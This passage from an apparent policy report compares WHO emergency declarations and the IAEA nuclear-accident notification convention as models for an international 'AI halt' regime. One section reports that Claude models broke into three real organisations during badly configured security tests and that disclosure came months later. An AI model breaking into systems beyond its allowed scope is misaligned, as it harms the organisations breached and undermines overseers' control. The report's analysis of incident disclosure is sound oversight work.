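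The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* explains that the Director-General must now decide whether each PHEIC is also a pandemic emergency. Governments rejected a proposed "early action alert" below the level of a PHEIC, so they added a higher level of alert for the worst cases but none for the uncertain early weeks, when earlier committees had hesitated most.

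The 2024 amendments did little to improve compliance. A new committee of states will oversee implementation, but it must be "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive". Berman and Sharma judged the new mechanisms mostly soft, consultative or voluntary in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)* (2024). The committee's first meeting was due to start on 31 August 2026, but six weeks earlier nobody had proposed its terms of reference, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026).

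Eleven states initially rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they needed parliamentary approval first. Germany and Canada have since withdrawn their rejections. According to the European Commission, Slovakia also rejected the amendments. *Update from the World Health Organization*, a WHO presentation from before Canada withdrew its rejection, listed the amendments as in force for 184 of the 197 parties.

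The WHO Director-General's recommendations remain non-binding under the amended rules, as the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* confirms. The American objection was political, and the US health department's press release *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) wrongly claimed that the WHO would gain the power to order lockdowns and travel restrictions.

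The United States also says it left the WHO on 22 January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). The WHO considers the withdrawal incomplete until the United States pays its debts, which CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* put at $278 million. American delegates did not attend the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of members, in May, and the Assembly suspended US voting rights for 2027, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. The WHO still lists the United States as a party to the IHR without the 2024 changes. In the WHO's view, the United States therefore still has a duty to report outbreaks to the organisation, even though it has withdrawn its staff and money.

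### Nine declarations and three refusals

By late November 2026 the WHO had set up 12 Emergency Committees and declared nine emergencies, according to Tribune Online's *Ebola* (2026). The table counts days from the first report that reached the WHO, official or not. The disease had often been spreading for weeks or months by then.

| Event | First report to the WHO | Declaration | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
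| H1N1 influenza | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 13 |
| Wild poliovirus | No single first report | 5 May 2014 | – |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Birth defects linked to Zika virus | 30 October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 94 |
| Ebola in eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox, worldwide spread | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |
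| Mpox, new strain in Central Africa | No single first report | 14 August 2024 | – |
| Bundibugyo Ebola | Early May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | About 7 to 16 |
| MERS | September 2012 | None, after ten meetings in 2013–15 | – |
| Yellow fever in Angola and Congo | January 2016 | None, after two meetings in 2016 | – |
| Ebola in western Congo | 8 May 2018 | None, after one meeting in May 2018 | – |

MERS, a respiratory disease that people catch mainly from camels, kills roughly a third of confirmed patients. It reached more than two dozen countries, and a 2015 outbreak centred on South Korean hospitals caused 186 cases. The WHO's emergency committee declined every time to call MERS an international emergency, because the virus was not spreading steadily from person to person outside hospitals. This was a reasonable reading of the criteria, and later events did not contradict it.

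The decisions on Ebola in eastern Congo are much harder to defend. The committee declined to call the outbreak an international emergency in October 2018, when at least 139 people had died, according to Sharjah24's *DRC Ebola outbreak not global emergency 'at this time'*. It declined again in April 2019 and a third time that June, when about 1,400 people had died and the virus had crossed into Uganda. In June it called the outbreak an emergency for Congo and the region but found that it did not meet all the criteria for an international one, according to Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern*. The acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said a declaration would do little good and could do considerable harm, mainly by provoking border closures, but the IHR criteria do not include whether a declaration would be useful. Tedros declared the emergency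 a month later, after a case in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border.

*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 66 committee statements on nine events. It found that committees interpreted the criteria vaguely, applied them inconsistently and often failed to explain which ones an event had met. Leaving the reasons unexplained is a serious defect when the decision to declare an emergency rests on judgement. Some of the inconsistency may have been sensible, since experts have reason to hesitate if they expect a declaration to backfire, but governments cannot plan around considerations that are missing from the published criteria.

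### Ebola in 2014

Reports of Guinea's Ebola outbreak reached the WHO in March 2014. The medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF) called the outbreak unprecedented on 31 March and out of control in June. The Associated Press later obtained internal messages from that June in which senior WHO staff discussed declaring an emergency and worried that the affected countries would take it as a hostile act. The WHO's emergency committee did not meet until August, by which time nearly 1,000 people had died. An independent panel commissioned by the WHO and led by Barbara Stocking found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration.

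Many people probably died because of the delay, although the declaration did not itself provide treatment beds. Large-scale foreign help arrived from September, after the United Nations Security Council took up the outbreak. *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone* (Kucharski, Camacho and colleagues, 2015) estimated that extra beds prevented about 57,000 cases in that country and would have prevented another 12,500 if they had opened a month earlier. These figures come from a transmission model, and an earlier declaration would have helped only if it had led donors to act sooner. The epidemic infected more than 28,600 people and killed over 11,000.

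### COVID-19 and the lost month

On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked China for verification the next day. China answered on 3 January with a report of 44 cases, missing the 24-hour deadline for an initial reply. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January, and on 20 January Chinese officials acknowledged that the disease was spreading between people.

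The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and split almost evenly over whether to declare an emergency. Opponents pointed to the small number of cases abroad, and several members disliked having to choose between a full emergency and no declaration at all. Tedros did not declare an emergency then. When the committee met again on 30 January, it supported a declaration almost unanimously, and he made one that day, when there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China.

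The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its members' request, reported in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021) that the WHO could have declared the emergency at the earlier meeting. The panel was harsher about what followed. It called February 2020 a "lost month" in which most governments waited to see what would happen instead of preparing tests, hospitals and contact tracing.

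Defenders of the WHO reply that its declaration gave enough warning and governments ignored it. The dates support them. The declaration came almost six weeks before Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March, and South Korea used the time well, approving its first commercial test in early February. If most governments didn't use February to prepare, declaring the emergency a week earlier in January would probably have changed little.

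But the alarm was less clear than this reply suggests. When the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, its emergencies over polio and over Ebola in Congo were still in force under the same label. Tedros also praised China's response and advised against restricting travel, which gave hesitant ministers little sense of urgency. Many governments acted only after he used the word "pandemic", which had no legal meaning in the IHR at the time. The new tier for pandemic emergencies fixes part of this problem if a Director-General uses it early.

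### Bundibugyo Ebola in 2026

Bundibugyo virus is a rare species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or specific treatment. In early May, the WHO learned of the first cases in Ituri province, in north-eastern Congo, and sent experts and half a million dollars, according to Infostart's *Ritka ebola-variáns okozta járvány miatt aggódnak az orvosok* (2026). A laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May, and Congo declared an outbreak the same day, according to WHO Africa (2026). Uganda confirmed two imported cases on 15 and 16 May.

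On 17 May, Tedros became the first WHO Director-General to declare a public health emergency of international concern without waiting for an emergency committee. The International Health Regulations allowed this because Congo and Uganda had been open about the risk. When the affected state agrees that there is an emergency, Article 12 directs the Director-General to consult the committee on recommendations. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, according to allAfrica (2026), and he issued temporary recommendations on 22 May.

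The WHO Director-General had little confirmed evidence when he declared the emergency. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic* (2026) listed eight laboratory-confirmed cases in Ituri, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected. Congo's previous large Ebola outbreak had reached thousands of cases before the WHO declared it an emergency.

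The quick declaration did not contain the disease. By 29 November Congo had 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to WHO figures in Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). The 2018–20 outbreak killed 2,299 people, although the WHO took 350 days to declare it an emergency. Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* reported that cases and deaths had risen about twice as fast as in the first six months of the West African epidemic.

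Much of the difference comes from things a declaration does not control. Health workers had a vaccine in 2018, but in 2026 vaccination of patients' contacts reportedly began only on 30 November, with an experimental vaccine. The WHO has verified at least 94 attacks on health services since the declaration, and some staff have gone unpaid since August. The critical delay also came before the first report. There were already 80 suspected deaths by mid-May, so the virus had been spreading unnoticed for some time.

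Congo has gone from two diagnostic laboratories to more than two dozen and now has nearly 2,000 treatment beds, according to a joint agency statement in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). Most of the early centres of the outbreak are under control, but the disease moved elsewhere, with 400 to 500 new cases a week in mid-November. Two-thirds of confirmed deaths occurred outside treatment centres. In Ituri, only 9% of MSF's patients had already been listed as known contacts, according to The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Deaths Pass 6,000 as Cases Climb* (2026). The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026) reports that Jean Kaseya, who heads the African Union's health agency, called coordination between Congo and its donors "a collective failure".

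Outside Congo the results were better. Uganda ended its outbreak in July after 20 cases and two deaths, and Kenya had recorded nine imported cases by late November. The early warning may have helped these countries prepare, but Uganda also had long experience with Ebola and had contained imported cases in 2019, before the WHO declared that year's emergency. Tedros kept the 2026 emergency in force after the committee met on 17 November.

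### Travel bans against advice

Compliance with WHO recommendations is weakest on travel. In 2014 the WHO advised against general bans on travel to or from countries with Ebola outbreaks. *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2017) reports that 58 of 196 countries exceeded or disregarded the WHO's recommendations, for example by refusing entry to foreigners who had recently been in West Africa.

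The same thing happened with COVID-19. By early February 2020 the WHO knew of about 70 countries that had restricted travel, and only about a third of them had reported their measures and reasons. *Do not violate the International Health Regulations during the COVID-19 outbreak* (Habibi, Burci and colleagues, 2020) argued that many of these restrictions broke Article 43. No government faced consequences for them. In May 2026 the WHO again told states not to close borders or restrict travel. The United States still stopped people who had been in Congo in the previous 21 days, including its own citizens, from boarding commercial flights home.

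States sometimes had good reason to ignore the WHO's advice against travel bans. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) estimated in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus* that China's closure of Wuhan reduced the number of cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. They also found that even very strict travel limits would achieve little unless countries reduced transmission at home. A ban can therefore delay the spread of a new respiratory virus by a few weeks. The WHO's case against bans is stronger for Ebola, because the disease spreads through body fluids and a ban can push travellers onto unmonitored routes and keep medical teams out.

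### Whether punishment teaches silence

Governments that report an outbreak honestly often suffer for it. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000) puts Peru's losses after it reported cholera in 1991 at about $770 million, and India's after an outbreak of plague in 1994 at close to $2 billion. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021. Four days later, 56 countries had travel measures in place against the variant, which had already reached Europe. South Africa's government complained that it was being punished for the quality of its science.

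Some countries have kept reporting outbreaks, even though the bans seem to give them a reason to keep quiet. Officials do weigh such consequences, and fear of offending governments and harming their economies slowed the WHO itself in 2014 and its committee in 2019. But South African scientists reported two further variants within months of the bans. In 2026 Congo announced its outbreak on the day of the laboratory result, and Uganda promptly reported its imported cases. Both countries could expect help as well as restrictions, and neither could have hidden a deadly outbreak for long.

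In the best-known cases of concealment, in 2003 and again in Wuhan, Chinese local officials seem to have feared their superiors more than foreign travel bans. Successful concealment leaves no record, so nobody can measure how common it is. On the available evidence, penalties probably delay reporting by days or weeks rather than prevent it. Such delays matter a great deal when a disease spreads fast, and the 2024 amendments do not compensate states that lose trade by reporting.

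### An alarm that leaves action to each state

Officials will declare an emergency when the decision depends on their judgement. At the WHO, they did so in nine of the 12 cases that reached a committee, and by 2026 the time from first report to declaration had fallen to about two weeks or less. That discretion also let them wait 350 days to declare one in Congo, for reasons outside the criteria for an emergency. After each declaration, some governments did less than the WHO advised, while others imposed restrictions it had warned against.

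When governments respond unevenly to a disease, those that respond well still save lives. But a single holdout could make an AI halt fail, so declaring a halt would have to trigger duties that governments had already accepted.

However, binding duties would make a declaration harder to issue. In 2019, committee members hesitated because they feared how governments would react, even though a declaration would have obliged nobody to do anything. The WHO may be willing to declare emergencies partly because a declaration requires so little. An official whose decision would shut down data centres in several countries would face far more pressure to wait.

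## The duty to report nuclear accidents

States created the nuclear accident regime because the Soviet Union kept quiet about the Chernobyl accident in 1986, yet the formal alarm still depends on the state that had the accident deciding to report it. The WHO, by contrast, can start asking questions because of a press article or a doctor's message.

### From Chernobyl to a treaty in five months

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 01:23 on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next afternoon but told no other government. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation alarm went off at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant, about 1,100 km away. Staff worked out that the contamination had come from outside the plant, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet television broadcast a short statement that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion. Poland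 began giving its children iodine on 29 April, relying on its own measurements. Iodine protects the thyroid best when taken before exposure or within a few hours, so the delay reduced the protection it could give.

The Soviet Union broke no treaty by staying silent about the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA had published guidelines in 1985 on reporting radioactive releases that cross borders, but they were voluntary. In July 1986, government experts met in Vienna and drafted two conventions in less than four weeks. The IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September. The Early Notification Convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, which it did on 27 October.

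Governments could agree the two 1986 conventions this quickly partly because the subject was narrow. Chernobyl had also exposed weaknesses in the law on preventing accidents and compensating victims, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law* (2022), but the conventions did not address either area. Governments linked the two main compensation treaties in 1988, but they did not agree a revised version of the IAEA's compensation treaty until 1997, and it did not enter into force until 2003.

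Most governments apparently prefer the convention's vague wording, which explains it better than hasty drafting does. A two-thirds majority of the parties can adopt amendments, but in 40 years the parties have not tightened the text.

### What a state must report

Under IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state has a duty to report only if an accident meets three conditions in Article 1:

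- It involves a listed facility or activity that belongs to the state, or to people or companies under its jurisdiction or control.
- It releases radioactive material, or is likely to.
- The release has crossed a border or may do so, and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The list covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including those on submarines and satellites, as well as fuel factories, waste stores, nuclear transport, and radioactive materials used in medicine, industry and farming. It leaves out nuclear weapons. Article 3 allows states to report other accidents voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers made political promises in 1986 to report accidents involving weapons.

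A state with a reportable accident must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any state that the release may physically affect, giving the nature, time and place of the accident. It must then "promptly" supply whatever further details it has at the time, including the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather, radiation measurements, and any steps to protect the public. The IAEA must immediately pass the first notice to all parties and its own members, and must provide the details to those who ask.

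The convention sets no penalty for failing to report and no deadline in hours, whereas the WHO's rules give a state 24 hours to report once it has assessed an event. If states disagree about whether one of them should have reported, they must first try to settle the matter among themselves. After a year, either side can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless the other has opted out of those procedures. By then it is too late to help people who needed iodine on the first day of the accident. Uzbekistan opted out in 2025, according to the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

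Most countries with reactors have joined the convention. NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 132 states and four international organisations as parties, including Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Japan but not North Korea.

The most important gap is in the third condition, because the convention doesn't specify the radiation dose or quantity of material at which a release becomes significant for another state. The government that would have to report the accident therefore decides whether the release is significant.

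### The European trigger and the IAEA's website

The European Community, now the EU, adopted a stricter rule in December 1987. A member that decides on widespread measures to protect its own population in a radiological emergency must notify the European Commission and any member likely to be affected. This trigger is harder to dispute than whether a release matters abroad, because a government can hardly deny having evacuated a town. Had the rule applied to the Soviet Union, its duty to report would have begun when it decided to evacuate Pripyat, the day before the alarm at Forsmark. Members that receive a warning must also report their own measurements and precautions, and the Commission can bring a case in the EU's court against a member that ignores its duties.

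The European trigger also has a weakness, because a government that takes no steps to protect its people has no duty to report. The trigger therefore works best among governments that would protect their citizens anyway.

The IAEA has made reporting easier without changing the law. In June 2011 it replaced its old website for emergency messages with the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), a restricted site where national officials post reports for their counterparts abroad. Officials can use it without first deciding whether Article 1 applies. Just over an hour after a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Japan on 1 January 2024, the IAEA's emergency manager received a USIE message about nuclear plants that might have been affected, according to Energy Jobline. In 2011 the first standard message from Japan took three hours.

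### Fukushima and the voluntary clause

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which left three reactors without adequate cooling. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, the plant's operator, TEPCO, first reported the emergency to the government at 15:42 local time. In its own log, TEPCO recorded the loss of power at 15:42 and a press announcement at 16:54, about 54 minutes after notifying the government, which suggests that it made the report at about 16:00.

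The first standard emergency message from Japan reached the IAEA at 17:45 and mentioned only the Onagawa plant. The second arrived an hour later and named Fukushima Daiichi. The table compares when events happened with when the IAEA received or passed on the news. The later entries may overstate Japan's delay, because they include the IAEA's own handling time.

| Event at Fukushima Daiichi | Time in Japan | News at the IAEA | Gap |
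|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of power | 11 March, 15:42 | 18:45, message received | 3 h 3 min |
| Preparations to vent Unit 1 | 12 March, 09:00 | 15:30, public update | 6 h 30 min |
| Explosion at Unit 1 | 12 March, 15:36 | 18:43, sent to contact points | 3 h 7 min |
| Venting of Unit 3 | 13 March, 09:20 | 21:35, public update | 12 h 15 min |
| Explosion at Unit 3 | 14 March, 11:01 | 11:45, sent to contact points | 44 min |

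The second explosion was reported much faster than the first, but the updates on venting in the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update* (2011) were slow. Venting deliberately releases gas from a reactor's containment to lower the pressure, so neighbours would want to know about it beforehand.

Disorganisation seems a better explanation for these delays than concealment. The prime minister's emergency headquarters held information that mattered abroad, but the IAEA did not receive it at first because the headquarters was not an official contact point. Much of the early material was press releases in Japanese, which IAEA staff translated themselves. When the IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, visited Tokyo in the first week, he pressed for timely official information, and the prime minister promised to improve its collection and delivery. By early June Japan had sent more than 950 messages.

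The IAEA could start work without waiting for Japan. Its own earthquake specialists alerted its emergency manager 56 minutes after the earthquake. At 18:39, the agency asked weather centres to model a possible release from Fukushima Daiichi, six minutes before Japan sent its first message naming the plant.

Critics faulted the IAEA for relaying Japanese information without saying what might happen next. The agency defended itself in a later technical report, stating that forecasting was not part of its role at the time. Governments therefore reached their own conclusions. The NEA found that 28 countries told their citizens in Japan to follow Japanese advice, while 12 recommended evacuating everyone within 80 km of the plant, four times the radius of Japan's evacuation zone.

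In September 2011 the IAEA's members adopted an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety, which asked the agency to analyse an emergency's potential consequences and forecast possible scenarios. Two years later they confirmed that this role covered all nuclear and radiological emergencies. This was an improvement, but the forecasts still depend heavily on data from the state where the accident happened, and the plan did not change that state's legal duty to report.

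According to a footnote in the Director General's report to the IAEA's board, IAEA (2011), Japan provided its information on the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl under Article 3, the voluntary clause. This was defensible, because the traces of the release that reached other continents were too small to threaten health there. But Article 1 also covers accidents that "may" affect another state, and in the first days nobody could rule out a much larger release.

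The number of formal notifications under the convention is not established, and any count depends on what qualifies. Fukushima clearly counts if voluntary reports are included, but not if only reports required by Article 2 are, and no later accident obviously meets that stricter definition. As with oil sharing, governments have relied on the flexible part of the system. The IAEA runs its emergency arrangements whether or not a state invokes the convention, so formal notification makes little difference in practice.

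### Two releases that Russia played down

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. The absence of other fission products suggested that it came from a plant that processes spent fuel, not from a reactor accident. IRSN, then France's institute for radiation safety, traced the cloud to an area between the Volga and the Urals. The suspected source was Mayak, a large Russian reprocessing plant in the southern Urals. In November Russia's weather service reported that ruthenium levels near Mayak had been almost 1,000 times higher than in the previous month. Russia denied that an accident had occurred, and no state has accepted responsibility.

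The amounts that reached most of Europe were harmless, generally no more than a few thousandths of a becquerel (one radioactive decay a second) per cubic metre of air. So even if Mayak was the source, Russia could argue that the release had no safety significance for another state and did not have to be reported. The danger was greater close to the source, and IRSN judged that an accident of this size in France would have required protective measures within a few kilometres. But the European rule might not have required a report either, because Russia announced no such measures.

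On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. The defence ministry first said radiation was normal. Five days later the weather service acknowledged that radiation in the nearby city of Severodvinsk had briefly risen to 4 to 16 times the normal level. In the days after the explosion, several Russian stations in the network used to detect nuclear tests stopped sending data. Russian officials said that sharing data was voluntary.

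Whether the convention covered Nyonoksa depends partly on what exploded. Rosatom spoke of a radioisotope power source, which makes energy from radioactive decay. The convention lists such sources only for space objects, so a military one at sea might fall outside it. American officials said the accident involved a missile powered by a nuclear reactor, and the convention lists all reactors. The third condition would still have been hard to meet, since other countries found no significant contamination. Russia could therefore conceal much of what happened without clearly breaking the treaty.

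### Nuclear sites under attack

The convention does not define "accident", so it is open to argument whether it covers damage from a deliberate attack. The question has become pressing. In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that attacks on nuclear facilities were rising (nuclear-news, *IAEA General Conference opens amid growing nuclear proliferation concerns*, 2026).

It is also unclear who must report an accident at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhya plant, the largest in Europe. Russia has controlled the plant since its forces seized it in March 2022, but it legally belongs to Ukraine. The convention's phrase "jurisdiction or control" could apply to both countries, and each could leave the reporting to the other.

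The IAEA has had staff at the plant since September 2022. On 16 September 2025 they reported shelling close to the site and smoke rising from three places nearby. By 3 October the plant had run on emergency back-up power for ten days, according to the IAEA statements collected in Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience*. On-site observers are the best remedy when the party responsible for reporting is unreliable, although they see only what the occupying force lets them see. Ukraine also has a strong motive to report, because each incident draws attention to the danger of the occupation.

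Iran had different incentives when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites in June 2025, because the attackers would have learned from a detailed damage report what they had hit and missed. Iran told the IAEA that radiation outside the sites had not risen, and measurements in neighbouring countries were consistent with this. But in early July it suspended cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left. Iran had given its neighbours the information they needed for their safety, which is roughly what the convention requires, and withheld most of the rest.

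### Whether monitoring makes up for a weak duty

Letting a state judge its own threshold is a serious flaw. Defenders reply that states report many events voluntarily, as Japan did, and that monitoring stations will expose those that stay silent. The drafters themselves relied partly on monitoring. Article 8 directs the IAEA to study a radiation monitoring system for any party that asks, has no nuclear activities of its own, and borders a nuclear state outside the convention.

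Monitoring has a good record of detecting large releases. Sweden detected the Chernobyl release within about two days, and European stations detected the ruthenium within days of its arrival. The chance of detection probably discourages governments from hiding a major reactor accident, since the attempt would fail and add to the embarrassment. But detectors only register material once it has arrived, when the best time for precautions may have passed. Monitoring also cannot force anyone to admit responsibility, as the ruthenium case showed.

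The convention has therefore worked best when a government already wanted to cooperate and worst when it had military or political secrets to protect. A reporting duty triggered by visible actions, like the European one, would leave less to dispute. With secretive governments, on-site observers would help more than better wording.

### Late disclosure of AI incidents in 2026

AI developers had similar reasons to keep quiet in 2026, and no international convention required them to report. OpenAI delayed telling Australia about access to a portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. Until a government knows about such access, it can't warn its citizens or check what happened to their records.

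Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed on 30 July that three of its AI models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. The incidents dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the earliest breach was at least three months old when the public learned of it. These dates do not show how much of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the breaches and how much came after. A duty to report "forthwith" would shorten only the time between noticing a breach and disclosing it. Earlier detection would require rules on how closely developers monitor their own systems.

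Anthropic did disclose the breaches, so voluntary reporting had some value, but a regime for an AI halt could not wait three months for such reports. One remedy, suggested by the European approach, is to require a report whenever a developer stops a run or withdraws a model for safety reasons. Developers might then hesitate to stop, so the penalty for hiding a problem would have to be worse than the embarrassment of reporting one.

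Monitoring from outside would also be harder. The victim of a computer break-in may find traces in its records, much as workers at Forsmark found radioactive dust, but a training run that stays inside its data centre leaves no such traces abroad. Other governments would have to look for chips and electricity use, or have inspectors in the building.

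## Contact points staffed around the clock

When Sweden asked Moscow about the radiation at Forsmark in April 1986, Soviet officials at first said they knew of no accident. Swedish diplomats had to guess which agency to ask, because no treaty named one. The nuclear conventions and the International Health Regulations now require every party to name a contact point that can answer at any hour.

For a contact point to work, other governments need its current address and telephone number, and someone must be on duty or on call at night. That person also needs authority to speak for the state, so that foreign governments can treat a warning as official. The office should acknowledge the messages it receives, because otherwise the sender can't tell whether a ministry is already acting on a message or nobody has read it.

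### One office for health, two for nuclear accidents

The IHR assign the whole job to a National IHR Focal Point. This must be a national centre rather than a named person, so that it stays open when an official is on leave. States must confirm its contact details with the WHO every year. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* (Hardiman, 2012) reports that all but one of the states then party to the rules had a focal point.

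The IAEA divides the work between two kinds of office. A national warning point receives alarms at any hour and alerts the right people. A national competent authority has the expertise and the power to send, confirm and explain messages for the state. One office can fill both roles.

| | Health (WHO) | Nuclear accidents (IAEA) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 4 of the IHR | Article 7 of the Early Notification Convention and Article 4 of the Assistance Convention |
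| Usual host | Health ministry | Often a control room that already works at night, plus the nuclear regulator |
| Message format | Mostly e-mail to a WHO regional office | Standard forms on the USIE website |
| Time to acknowledge | 24 hours for a WHO request to verify an event | No deadline in the conventions |
| Backup channels | Telephone and alternative contacts | Telephone, e-mail and fax |

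The nuclear arrangement lets a night-shift officer pass on an alarm without understanding reactors. Its weakness is that staff at the warning point may be unable to say more until they reach someone at the competent authority.

By 2023, the IAEA had more than 270 contact points and more than 1,400 registered USIE users, according to *IAEA 67th General Conference*, a summary by WNTI, an industry body for nuclear transport. The agency's emergency centre responds to about 40 events a year, so the channels get regular use. During the Fukushima accident, the centre was in full response mode for 54 days, with every shift staffed. The IAEA shares its contact list only with states and relevant international organisations, to keep the lines free for emergencies.

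### From a district clinic to other capitals

Suppose a doctor in a rural district sees several deaths from an unknown fever. Under the IHR, the news should travel like this:

1. The doctor tells the district health office, which informs the province and then the national ministry.
2. National officials assess the event within 48 hours.
3. If it meets the criteria, the focal point notifies the WHO's regional office within 24 hours, usually by e-mail. In many countries it needs approval from other ministries first.
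4. The WHO checks the details and posts them on its Event Information Site, a secure website for focal points.
5. Focal points in other countries pass the warning to their own hospitals, laboratories and border officials.

The two deadlines give a country three days to notify the WHO after the news reaches the national level. Neither deadline covers the time the news takes to get there, which is where the critical delay came in the 2026 Ebola outbreak.

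The nuclear route is shorter because a reactor has an operator who knows whom to call. The operator tells the regulator, and the competent authority posts a form on USIE. The IAEA then checks that the message is genuine and alerts the warning points, which call their own experts. An office outside this chain can still delay information, as the Japanese prime minister's emergency headquarters did in 2011.

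### How often somebody answers

The IAEA tests its contact points with an exercise called ConvEx-1, which it says checks the communication links and how fast the offices respond. The share of states that answer and their response times are not established.

The health figures are much better. The WHO's office for the Western Pacific has run a drill called Exercise Crystal almost every year since 2008. Staff contact the focal points, present a mock emergency and record what each office does. Goddard, Khut and Samaan (2025) analysed 16 of these drills in *Exercise Crystal*. On average, WHO staff reached 99% of participants by e-mail but only 64% by telephone. Telephone contact was worst in 2016, when staff reached 8 of 28.

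On average, 80% of participants notified the WHO of the mock event. The share rose from 28% in 2011 to more than 90% in several later years, then fell to 57% in 2024. That year, all 35 participating offices answered e-mail and joined a video call, but only 20 sent a notification. Since 31 of the 35 supplied information for the Event Information Site, at least 11 shared details without formally notifying the WHO. They may have misunderstood the procedure or decided that the event, an outbreak of an insect-borne virus, did not require notification.

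These averages overstate the region's performance because they leave out offices that did not take part, and participation averaged 78%. The drills also can't show how an office behaves when reporting a real event might reduce its country's trade.

An e-mail may be enough for an outbreak that develops over days, but it is much less useful during a reactor accident at night, when someone needs to wake the person who decides whether to distribute iodine. A telephone success rate of 64% would be a serious weakness in that situation.

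### Waiting for permission

People who study these offices commonly think that someone usually answers the phone, but that the official who answers may not speak without permission. The best evidence comes from a study that the WHO commissioned just before COVID-19. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, Packer, Halabi and colleagues (2021) invited all 196 focal points to complete an online questionnaire in October and November 2019 and received 121 responses, 105 of them complete.

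About 96% of respondents had the expertise to discuss a reportable event with the WHO, and only 4% didn't know how to reach their WHO contact. But just 55% thought that most or all of their colleagues in other relevant ministries knew how and when to involve them.

More than 35% of respondents needed clearance from other ministries or agencies before notifying the WHO. Asked what affected how promptly they reported, 41% named a lack of authority to notify and 41% named political challenges. By comparison, just over 10% said their country had no system for keeping the office reachable at all times, and about 17% lacked adequate information technology.

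*National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) adds detail from 25 interviews on what clearance involves. Other ministries may check the report's accuracy, and some departments consider what harm it could do to the country. Many of the officials who must approve a notification are unfamiliar with the IHR, so a focal point may have to spend part of the 24 hours explaining the rules to a more senior official.

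According to Packer and colleagues, a committee that reviewed the International Health Regulations (IHR) during the COVID-19 pandemic said of focal points that "their limited authority and status often lead to delays in notification".

In the survey, about 69% of respondents said they usually notified the WHO within 24 to 48 hours of determining that an event was reportable, and 28% said they needed 48 to 72 hours. The limit is 24 hours after assessment, so more than a quarter of offices routinely missed it by at least a day, and many of the others may have missed it too.

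Deliberate failure to report seems much rarer. Only 5% of respondents said they had ever decided not to notify the WHO of a possible international emergency, and Wilson and colleagues found no evidence of intentional non-compliance. This evidence is weak, because officials have reason not to admit non-compliance to researchers whom the WHO had engaged. The offices that ignored the survey may also have been those that performed worst.

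Staff turnover appears to be a smaller problem in the survey than in the interviews. Interviewees described frequent departures and absences that left offices short of trained people, but 59% of survey respondents had worked at their focal point for five years or more. However, each office chose who would respond and probably picked someone experienced. Half of the offices had no plan for training their staff.

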